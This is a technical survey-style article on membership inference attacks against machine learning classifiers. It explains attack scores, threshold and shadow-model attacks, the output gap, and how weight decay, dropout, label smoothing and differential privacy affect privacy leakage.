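# Label smoothing, dropout and weight decay as protection against membership inference

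## Membership inference attacks and the scores they read

An attacker uses a membership inference attack to find out whether a machine learning model's training set contained a particular example. The attacker already has the example, such as a photograph or medical record, submits it to the trained model and studies the output. Examples from the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. The attack works on many classifiers because they tend to make more confident predictions on members, especially when they have overfitted, meaning they perform much better on their training data than on new data.

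Regularisation methods change training to limit overfitting, so researchers have often suggested them as a defence against membership inference. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and label smoothing trains the model towards slightly softened labels. In *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020) tested eight methods and found that the protection was uneven and that label smoothing sometimes made attacks easier.

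Learning that a person's record was in a training set does harm when membership in that set reveals something private. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on its own patients, where anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person was a patient there. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), the first paper to attack machine learning classifiers in this way, points to models that concern a single disease, such as one for choosing a drug dose, where membership can reveal that the patient has the disease. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to earlier work by Homer and colleagues, who showed that published statistics about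 a genomic dataset can reveal that a person's genome is in it.

Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from the broader risk of inferring sensitive traits. A model may learn a correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disposition to a disease, which anyone can then apply to people who never contributed data. A model that generalises cannot avoid this. Membership inference concerns only what the model reveals about people in its training set beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

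### From logits to loss

A classifier with $n$ classes computes $n$ real numbers for each input, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probability $p_i$ is the model's confidence in class $i$, and $p_y$ is the true-class confidence, where $y$ is the correct class. In the usual black-box setting, the attacker sees the whole vector $p$ but not the model's internals.

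Training compares $p$ with a target $t$, ordinarily a one-hot label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all others. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i t_i \log p_i$, which reduces to $-\log p_y$ for a one-hot label. Each training step changes the weights to lower this loss on members, which pushes their true-class confidence towards 1. Non-members do not affect these updates.

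### Four scores

Most of the simpler attacks boil the output vector down to a single number. Four are in common use:

- True-class loss: $\ell = -\log p_y$
- Maximum confidence: $\max_i p_i$
- Entropy: $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$
- Modified entropy: $M = -\sum_{j \neq y} p_j \log(1 - p_j) - (1 - p_y)\log p_y$

Members tend to have low loss, high maximum confidence, low entropy and low modified entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. Of these scores, only loss and modified entropy require the correct label.

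For example, a classifier with three classes might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to the output vector (0.936, 0.047, 0.017). This output is right if the correct class is 1 and a confident mistake if it is 2. The scores for these two cases, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Score | Class 1 correct | Class 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| True-class loss | 0.066 | 3.066 |
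| Maximum confidence | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Entropy | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Modified entropy | 0.007 | 5.500 |

Entropy and maximum confidence do not depend on the true label $y$, so an attacker using either one would treat a confident mistake exactly like an equally confident correct prediction. But a confident mistake is much more likely to come from a non-member, since training would normally have corrected it on a member. Song and Mittal devised modified entropy to fix this. Their score always falls as the probability of the correct class rises and always rises with the probability of any wrong class. Ordinary entropy cannot do this because its term $-x \log x$ rises and then falls as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Modified entropy replaces that term with $-(1-x)\log x$ for the correct class, which only falls, and $-x\log(1-x)$ for each wrong class, which only rises. A correct prediction with probability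 1 has a modified entropy of 0, and a wrong one with probability 1 has an infinite modified entropy.

### Threshold attacks

To turn a score into an attack, the attacker needs a cut-off. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proposed using the model's mean training loss. The attacker queries the model once with the example, computes the loss from the true-class confidence, and calls the example a member if its loss is below the mean. The only other thing the attacker needs to know is that mean, which developers often publish along with a model. If the mean were 0.1, the confident success above (loss 0.066) would count as a member and the confident mistake (loss 3.066) as a non-member.

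Yeom and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It identified over 99% of members on all three datasets. Its precision, the share of accused examples that were members, was 0.505 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.694 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and 0.874 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). Accusing every example would give a precision of 0.5, so the attack did barely better than that on MNIST. Its precision on CIFAR-10 implies that it also accused about 440 of every 1,000 non-members.

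In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement that the attacker know the correct label, which can be hard to get in medical settings. Their attacker calls an example a member if the model's maximum confidence exceeds a cut-off. To choose the cut-off without any training data, the attacker feeds the model random inputs, such as images of pure noise, and assumes that the model handles them as it handles non-members. With 1,000 random inputs, a cut-off that only the top 10% exceeded worked well on most of the datasets they tried. No fixed cut-off, such as 50% confidence, worked on all of them. They also found that entropy separated members from non-members almost as well as maximum confidence, with low entropy indicating membership.

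Song and Mittal's results are less favourable to entropy. They set a separate cut-off for each class, which raised attack accuracy by roughly one to four percentage points on Texas100, a set of hospital stays that the model classifies by main procedure. They also tested the simplest attack, which labels an example a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The table gives the accuracy of each attack on undefended models, where guessing scores 50%. Purchase100 contains shopping records, and Location30 contains location check-ins.

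| Dataset | Model's test accuracy | Correctness | True-class confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 52.3% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
| Location30 | 60.7% | 68.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Purchase100 | 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |

Entropy falls far behind on the two datasets where the model makes many mistakes on new data, but only slightly behind on the other two. This fits the worked example, because an attacker loses more by ignoring the correct label when the model is wrong more often on non-members. On Texas100 and Location30, entropy did worse than checking whether the prediction was right. True-class confidence and modified entropy are close on all the datasets. A cut-off on true-class confidence is the same attack as a cut-off on loss, because the loss is the negative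 logarithm of that confidence.

### Classifiers trained on output vectors

A threshold attack commits the attacker in advance to a view of how members differ, namely that they have lower loss or higher confidence. Shokri and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to find the difference. Their difficulty was that training it requires outputs with known membership, and the attacker does not know who is in the target model's training set. They got round this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The procedure runs like this:

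1. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of it, if possible with the same algorithm or the same commercial service as the target.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training examples and with an equal number of examples held out from it, and marks every output vector "in" or "out".
3. The attacker sorts these vectors by correct class and trains one attack classifier per class to predict the mark.
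4. To attack the target, the attacker queries it with the example in question and passes the output vector to the attack classifier for the example's class.

Step 3 uses separate classifiers because the distribution of outputs depends heavily on the correct class. The attacker may train the shadow models on noisy versions of similar records, or on synthetic records made by altering random inputs until the target classifies them with high confidence. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. They tested the attack on shopping-record models that they had trained on cloud services in default configurations. Its median accuracy was 94% against the models trained on Google's service and 74% against those trained on Amazon's. With fully synthetic shadow data, it still reached 90% against the Google models.

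Salem and colleagues showed that much of this apparatus is unnecessary. They trained one shadow model and one attack classifier, and gave the classifier only the three largest probabilities, in descending order. On CIFAR-100, this attack had a precision and a recall (the share of members found) of 0.95 each, against 0.95 and 0.94 for the original method with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers. The shadow data also need not resemble the target's. An attack classifier built from newsgroup texts reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 against the CIFAR-100 image model. That model was a very easy target, though. Its training accuracy was 78 percentage points higher than its test accuracy, a gap that nobody would accept in a deployed model.

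Kaya and colleagues used a variant with a stronger attacker, who already knows some of the target's members and non-members and trains the attack classifier directly on the target's outputs for them, with no shadow model. This classifier can exploit any regular difference between the output vectors of members and non-members, including one in the opposite direction from the one a threshold attack assumes. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) covers attackers who see only the predicted class and no probabilities.

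### Measuring an attack

Yeom and colleagues define success through an experiment. Someone trains a model, flips a fair coin, and hands the attacker either a random member or a fresh example from the same population, depending on the coin. The attacker must say which. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Their measure is the advantage:

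$$\text{advantage} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

An attack's advantage is its true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR), so random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. The mean-loss attack on CIFAR-10, with a TPR near 1 and an FPR near 0.44, has an advantage of just over 0.55. If an attacker sees only the model's outputs, their advantage is at most the total variation distance between the output distributions for members and non-members.

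An attack's advantage depends on the cut-off applied to its score. To compare scores without choosing a cut-off, researchers vary it over its whole range, plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member, and guessing gives 50%. Salem and colleagues' maximum-confidence score had an AUC above 80% on several datasets.

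Accuracy and advantage are both averages over everyone, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that averages are the wrong thing to look at. They compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, and hence an advantage of 0.001. If the attacker is allowed only one false accusation per 100,000 non-members, Attack A still catches about 100 of every 100,000 members, all of them in the group where it is never wrong. Attack B is equally unsure about everyone, so its attacker can only withhold accusations at random and catches about one.

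Carlini and colleagues report an attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it identifies, at a low false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. They typically use an FPR of 0.1% or 0.001%. At a high FPR, an attack's positive results are unreliable when members are rare. If one candidate in a hundred were a member and an attack had a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.44, about 98% of the candidates it labeled as members would be non-members.

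The loss threshold does poorly when measured by true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). The paper that introduced the LiRA attack tested the threshold on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. It was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of examples with the lowest losses, which it should have been best at identifying as members. Among the 1% with the highest losses it was right every time. A high loss is good evidence that an example was not in the training set, but a low loss may only mean that the example is easy. In the paper's comparison of attacks, the loss threshold had an accuracy of 59.4% and a TPR of 0.0% at an FPR of 0.1%. An older attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about outliers, had a lower accuracy of 53.5% but a TPR of 2.2%. LiRA compares each example's score with the scores expected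 for that example with and without training on it. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), TPR at low FPR has since become the usual measure, but much of the work on regularisation predates that change and reports accuracy or advantage.

A developer can also limit the attacker's advantage in advance by training with differential privacy. A randomised training procedure $T$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible trained models, $\Pr[T(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}} \Pr[T(d') \in S] + \delta$. Smaller $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee. At every step, DP-SGD shrinks any example's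 gradient that exceeds a maximum length, adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients, and adds the step's privacy loss to a running total. For $\delta = 0$, Yeom and colleagues proved that no membership attack can have an advantage above $e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}} - 1$. This bound is informative only when $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ is below about 0.69, because no advantage can exceed 1.

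## The output gap and why overfitting opens it

Threshold attacks and attack classifiers can succeed only to the extent that the model's outputs on members differ from its outputs on non-members, a difference called the output gap. The case for regularisation as a defence depends on measuring this gap accurately, because several quantities that are easier to compute can shrink while the gap stays wide.

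### A distance between two distributions

Suppose someone trains a model on a random training set, picks a random member and writes down what the attacker would see: the output vector and, if the attacker knows it, the correct label. Many repetitions, each with a new training set, build up a distribution $P_{\text{in}}$. The same procedure with fresh examples from the population gives a distribution $P_{\text{out}}$. The output gap is the distance between the two. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, call it the distributional-generalization gap and leave open how to measure the distance. For membership inference the natural choice is the total variation distance:

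$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{in}}, P_{\text{out}}) = \max_R \left[ P_{\text{in}}(R) - P_{\text{out}}(R) \right]$$

Here $R$ ranges over all sets of possible outputs. Any attack that applies one rule to the outputs amounts to a choice of $R$, the set of outputs it labels as members. Its true positive rate is $P_{\text{in}}(R)$, its false positive rate is $P_{\text{out}}(R)$, and its advantage is the difference in the brackets. The total variation distance therefore equals the advantage of the best possible attack of this kind. Randomising decisions on doubtful outputs doesn't improve on this, because the advantage of a randomised rule is an average of the advantages of fixed rules.

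The best $R$ contains every output that is more common among members than among non-members. The following invented figures illustrate this for a model whose outputs fall into three bands.

| True-class confidence | Members | Non-members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5% | 25% | −20 points |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 15% | 25% | −10 points |
| Above 0.9 | 80% | 50% | +30 points |

An attacker who labels only the top band as members has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Including the middle band catches another 15% of members but wrongly flags another 25% of non-members, so the advantage falls to 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. The total variation distance is 0.30, which is also half the sum of the absolute differences between the member and non-member shares in each band.

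Processing the outputs can never increase this distance, and a reversible transformation leaves it unchanged (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles et al., 2022, *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*). An attacker who reduces the output vector to its loss may therefore lose information but cannot gain any. Dividing all logits by a constant before publishing the probabilities hides nothing if the model reports them in full precision, because the attacker can undo the division.

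Nobody can compute the distance exactly for a large classifier. With 100 classes, almost every output vector in a finite sample is unique, so counting matches would show almost no overlap between members and non-members. Researchers instead run attacks and report the advantage they achieve, which is a lower limit on the gap, so a weak attack may miss a wide one. The distance also averages over training sets, so an individual model can be easier or harder to attack than the average. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, compare one fixed model's softmax outputs on its training set with those on a validation set. They use a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes a chosen family of functions of the outputs and finds the largest difference between the two sets' averages.

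Limiting an attacker to one rule for every photograph can weaken the attack. Suppose models give an easy photograph a confidence of 0.99 if they were trained on it and 0.9 if they were not, while the figures for a hard photograph are 0.9 and 0.5. A score of 0.9 could then come from a hard member or an easy non-member, so the best single rule has an advantage of 0.5. An attacker who knows which scores to expect for each photograph, as in LiRA, makes no mistakes in this example. The total variation result covers this attacker only if the distance is between joint distributions of the output and the expected scores.

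### What the accuracy gap and the mean loss reveal

The accuracy gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, measures the output gap for an attacker who learns only whether the model's prediction is right. Such an attacker can call every correctly classified example a member. The true positive rate is then the training accuracy and the false positive rate is the test accuracy, so the advantage is the accuracy gap. Song and Mittal's attack accuracy of 64.4% on Texas100 therefore corresponds to an accuracy gap of about 29 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues prove that no attacker with the same information can do better than this attack.

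A model with an accuracy gap therefore always leaks membership, by at least that amount. A model can also leak more than this, or leak without an accuracy gap, because its outputs contain more information than whether each prediction is correct. On CIFAR-100, Song and Mittal's attack had an advantage of 0.17 when it used correctness and 0.47 when it used true-class confidence. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found that attackers had an advantage of 0.22 against a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy gap of 12 points. Confidence can differ greatly between training and test data even when the accuracy gap is smaller. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, had a CIFAR-10 model whose mean test loss was 71 times its mean training loss, although the accuracies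 were only about six points apart.

Yeom and colleagues proved a similar result for any loss that cannot exceed some maximum $B$. Their attacker computes the loss $\ell$ of the example, calls it a non-member with probability $\ell/B$, and otherwise calls it a member. On average the attacker accuses a share $1 - L_{\text{train}}/B$ of members and a share $1 - L_{\text{test}}/B$ of non-members, where $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ are the mean losses on the two groups. Subtracting gives

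$$\text{advantage} = \frac{L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}}}{B}$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then $B = 1$ and the attack becomes the correctness attack.

The theorem shows that overfitting, in the sense of a higher mean loss on new data, is enough for a membership attack to work. The advantage it guarantees depends on the maximum loss $B$, but cross-entropy has no maximum, because $-\log p_y$ grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. A developer could impose one by never letting a probability fall below one in ten million, for example, which makes $B$ about 16. Jebreel and Sánchez report a CIFAR-100 model with a mean training loss of 0.12 and a mean test loss of 1.22. With $B = 16$, the theorem gives an advantage of only 0.07. The correctness attack has an advantage of 0.27, the difference between the model's training accuracy of 96.75% and its test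 accuracy of 69.30%. The theorem's attack is therefore useful for the proof, but a real attacker would do better with the correctness attack.

Both results are cases of a general fact. For any function of the output with values between 0 and 1, the difference between its mean on members and its mean on non-members is at most the total variation distance between the two output distributions, and the best-chosen function reaches that bound. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) use this in *What You See is What You Get* to distinguish two kinds of generalisation. Ordinary generalisation requires similar average loss on training and test data. Distributional generalisation requires similar averages for every such function, which equal averages for one function don't guarantee.

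They also prove that differential privacy guarantees the stronger kind. With $\delta = 0$, the distance is at most $(e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}} + 1)$. At $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}} = 1$ this is 0.46, whereas Yeom and colleagues' limit rules nothing out. Mahloujifar and colleagues get tighter limits by analysing DP-SGD directly. Their attacker sees the model, knows every other training example and must tell whether the developer added one more. For $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}} = 4$ they lower the limit on this attacker's advantage from about 0.97 to about 0.36.

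### Calibration is a separate matter

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if its confidence in each prediction equals the probability that the prediction is right, so 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration error compares confidence with correctness, whereas the output gap compares members with non-members, so either can be zero when the other is not.

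Poor calibration and membership leakage are different problems. Suppose a model is always right about members with a confidence of 1.0, and gives every non-member a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated on both groups, but an attacker can tell the groups apart by confidence alone. If a model instead gives every input a confidence of 0.99 and is right about 60% of members and 60% of non-members, with nothing else to distinguish them, it is badly calibrated but reveals nothing about membership. The two problems often occur together because an overfitted model tends to be too confident, and Jebreel and Sánchez cite theoretical work in which LiRA's advantage grows with miscalibration. But the usual repair, dividing all logits by one constant, can correct calibration while leaving the output gap in place.

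### Leakage without overfitting

Overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a training algorithm that uses secret keys to generate a few extra inputs with arbitrary labels for each member, and trains the model on these too. An attacker who holds the keys generates the same extra inputs for a candidate example and checks whether the model returns the expected labels. With 10 classes and three keys, a non-member would pass this check by chance about once in 1,000 times. Convolutional networks trained this way lost very little accuracy and generalised normally on ordinary data. The gap between their outputs on members and non-members can be almost zero, because the attack uses their outputs on the extra inputs instead.

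The rigged algorithm needs a dishonest developer, but *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) describes leakage that can happen without one. A model that generalises well can still reveal particular members if those examples have a unique influence on it. Regularisation may remove some of the noise that such an example adds, but not the influence the model needs to predict well.

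Researchers disagree about how closely leakage follows the accuracy gap. Li, Li and Ribeiro found the two tightly related across many attacks. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, found a much weaker relation when they measured leakage with LiRA. The difference in attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. An attack that scores well on average picks up the model's mistakes on non-members, so its accuracy follows the accuracy gap almost automatically. LiRA gets much of its power from a minority of unusual members, which hardly affect average accuracy.

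### Why one-hot training opens the gap

The way overfitting arises in an ordinary classifier follows from the cross-entropy loss. For a one-hot label with correct class $y$, the loss written in terms of the logits is

$$\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, the model's confidence in class $k$. The first term contributes −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient on each logit is therefore the output minus the label:

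$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

Gradient descent raises the correct class's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to $p_k$. Softmax probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 when the logits are finite, so neither change ever reaches zero. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which proposed label smoothing, points out that the model can only approach the minimum loss, by making the correct class's logit much larger than all the others.

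In the earlier three-class example, with logits 4, 1 and 0 and class 1 correct, the model already classifies the input correctly with a confidence of 0.936. The gradients are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017, so the next step still raises the logit of 4 and lowers the other two. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 doesn't change the predicted class, but it cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the training loss. Accuracy on members can't rise any further at that point, but the loss can keep falling. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) attributes overconfident networks to this continuing push towards probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

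Larger logits alone do not open an output gap, however. Doubling every logit on every input is reversible, so it leaves the total variation distance unchanged. The difference in mean loss can still grow, because confident mistakes on non-members incur a higher loss. If class 2 were correct in the example, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. Some of the logit growth in real networks seems to be shared across inputs. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that its average logit size grew during training both for images like those in CIFAR-10 and for photographs of house numbers, which it had never been trained to recognise.

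The gap comes from the part of the growth that is specific to members. Each member influences the weights throughout training, and a network with enough weights can lower the loss on an unusual photograph by responding to details found only in that photograph. Non-members' logits also change, because the model uses the same weights for all inputs, but no training step corrects its mistakes on them. Members that the model would otherwise have misclassified end up with a low loss, while equally difficult non-members keep a high one.

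Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, observed this in an image classifier trained on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. Most members and non-members had low losses, and the two distributions overlapped heavily there. The distributions differed in a tail of high losses that consisted mainly of non-members. The members that LiRA identified most confidently had low losses under the attacked model but high losses under models trained without them, so training on them had moved them out of the tail. Dodd and colleagues argue that this happens less when the training set contains many near-duplicates, because the model would then treat an example much the same even if it had not been trained on it.

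The part of the gap that best predicts attack success varies with the model. Across 10 image architectures and four datasets, Dodd and colleagues predicted LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% from a statistic of the high-loss tail, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For five sizes of the language model GPT-2, whose loss distributions were more symmetric, the AUC of the plain loss attack was the better predictor, with a typical error of 1.8 points.

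The gap also widens as training goes on. Khalil and colleagues plotted members' and non-members' logit-scaled confidences at several points during training on CIFAR-10, and the two distributions moved apart as the accuracy gap grew. Increasing the network's size from about 770,000 parameters to about 11 million raised the accuracy gap from 12 to 16 points and the attacker's advantage from 0.22 to 0.28, though the two networks also differed in architecture.

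### Equal means, different distributions

One-hot training makes members' confidence higher, but comparing average confidence can miss other differences between members and non-members. Suppose a model gives every member a true-class confidence of exactly 0.8, and gives non-members 0.6 or 1.0 equally often. The mean is 0.8 for both groups. The accuracy gap is also zero, because the correct class always has more than half the probability, so the model classifies everything correctly. The AUC of the confidence score is 50%, because a random member scores higher than a random non-member exactly half the time.

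| Accuse when confidence is | TPR | FPR | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best single cut-off gets an advantage of 0.5. A two-sided rule that labels only the middle scores as members classifies every case correctly, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest it can be. A single cut-off achieves the full distance only when members become steadily more common, relative to non-members, as the score rises. That condition fails here because every score of 0.8 belongs to a member and every score of 0.6 or 1.0 belongs to a non-member.

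The same thing happens in less artificial cases. In their paper on disparate vulnerability, Kulynych and colleagues describe a model that has the same average loss on training and test data, but whose test loss is concentrated on a few individuals. Yeom and colleagues analyse regression models, which predict a number, and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero for both members and non-members. If the errors on non-members have twice the standard deviation, an attacker who guesses that examples with small errors in either direction are members has an advantage of about 0.32. The average squared error would differ between the two groups, although the average error is zero for both.

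### The usual argument for regularisation

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a recent version of the explanation that most of the literature shares: attacks exploit differences between the output distributions of members and non-members, and overfitting enlarges those differences. Jebreel and Sánchez describe how this motivated the use of weight decay, dropout and other standard techniques as defences. The full argument runs as follows:

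1. A membership inference attack needs an output gap.
2. Fitting one-hot labels closely creates an output gap.
3. Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training labels.

Therefore, regularised models resist membership inference.

Premise 1, the total variation result, holds for attackers who judge every example by applying the same rule to the model's output on that example. Attackers who know what to expect for each example, or who query the model on other inputs, can succeed with a smaller gap. Premise 2 rests on the gradient argument and on the distributions researchers have measured. But fitting one-hot labels closely is only one way to create a gap. The model in the thought experiment has a gap even though it is never very confident about a member.

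Premise 3 roughly describes the purpose of regularisation, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion. A looser fit protects members only if it brings the whole distribution of their outputs closer to that of non-members. A method might lower members' average confidence to match that of non-members, yet leave members' outputs bunched in a narrow band where non-members' outputs rarely fall. Soft labels could have this effect because they train the model towards a fixed confidence below 1 on every member. Differential privacy provably limits the total variation distance. Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing have no such guarantee, so the case for them depends on experiments, including attacks that can detect members whose confidence is unusually low or unusually uniform.

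## How weight decay and dropout limit the fit to training examples

People who recommend regularisation as a defence usually assume that it limits how closely a model fits its training labels. Weight decay adds a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, which stops a simple classifier from becoming fully confident about its training examples. Dropout trains the model with random parts missing, but the model can still become almost certain about its training examples.

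### Weight decay

A developer who uses weight decay minimises the mean training loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $L$ is the mean loss on members, $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength. Some authors leave out the factor of ½, which makes the same $\lambda$ twice as strong. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\theta$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

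$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla L(\theta) + \lambda\theta) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$$

Each step shrinks every weight by the same small proportion and then makes the ordinary correction for the loss. At a minimum the two changes cancel:

$$\nabla L(\theta^*) = -\lambda\theta^*$$

With weight decay, the gradient of the training loss is not zero at the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, unless every weight is zero. The model could fit its members better, but this would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss. The gradient of the loss on each logit is the output minus the label, so the gradient would be zero if the model gave every member a true-class confidence of 1. Some members must therefore have a confidence below 1 and a loss above 0.

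A classifier with a single weight $w$ and two classes shows how much loss remains. Suppose its one training example gets a true-class confidence of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. Training then minimises

$$\ln(1 + e^{-w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - p = \lambda w$, so the confidence $p$ can reach 1 only if $\lambda$ is zero.

| λ | Weight at the minimum | True-class confidence | Loss on the member |
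|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows without limit | Tends to 1 | Tends to 0 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Lower confidence doesn't protect the member in this example, because a non-member with the same input would get the same output. Weight decay can help only by limiting what the model learns that is specific to one member. In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) found such learning in a face-recognition network. The network identified Tony Blair by his face in test photographs, but in one training photograph it relied on the distinctive pink background.

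A linear classifier shows what weight decay does to such a detail. Suppose a developer trains the classifier on $n$ photographs, and one weight $v$ responds only to the pink background, which appears in one of them. The loss on that photograph makes up $1/n$ of the mean loss, and no other photograph affects $v$. At the minimum,

$$v = \frac{1 - p}{n\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct class for that photograph. The background can therefore add at most $1/(n\lambda)$ to the logit. Suppose there are 100 photographs, and the rest of the model gives this one a logit of −2, for a confidence of 0.12. With $\lambda = 0.001$ the background raises the confidence to 0.71, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ only to 0.23. An equally unusual non-member stays at 0.12 either way, because the model has learned no weight for its peculiarities. The factor $1/n$ does not apply to a weight that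 responds to all the photographs, so weight decay suppresses the memorised detail much more than the common features.

This limit does not carry over to deep networks. A deep network can amplify a detail a little in each layer, so modest weights can have a large combined effect. Training also usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum. The strength of the decay matters too. Of the defences tested in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, only strong L2 regularisation and differential privacy meaningfully reduced leakage.

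Shrinking the weights directly is equivalent to adding a penalty on them to the loss under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient using the sizes of its recent gradients. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so some weights shrink proportionally more than others, whereas direct shrinking reduces them all by the same proportion. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on image classifiers and found that direct shrinking gave better test accuracy wherever they differed.

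### Weight decay with batch normalisation

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the input to each unit during training. Let $X$ hold a unit's inputs for a batch of examples and let $w$ be its weights. The unit ordinarily passes $Xw$ to its activation function, and with batch normalisation it passes

$$\frac{Xw - \mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $Xw$ over the batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. Doubling all the weights doubles $Xw$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the unit's output does not change. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, points out that the L2 penalty can then become as small as one likes without making the model's function any simpler.

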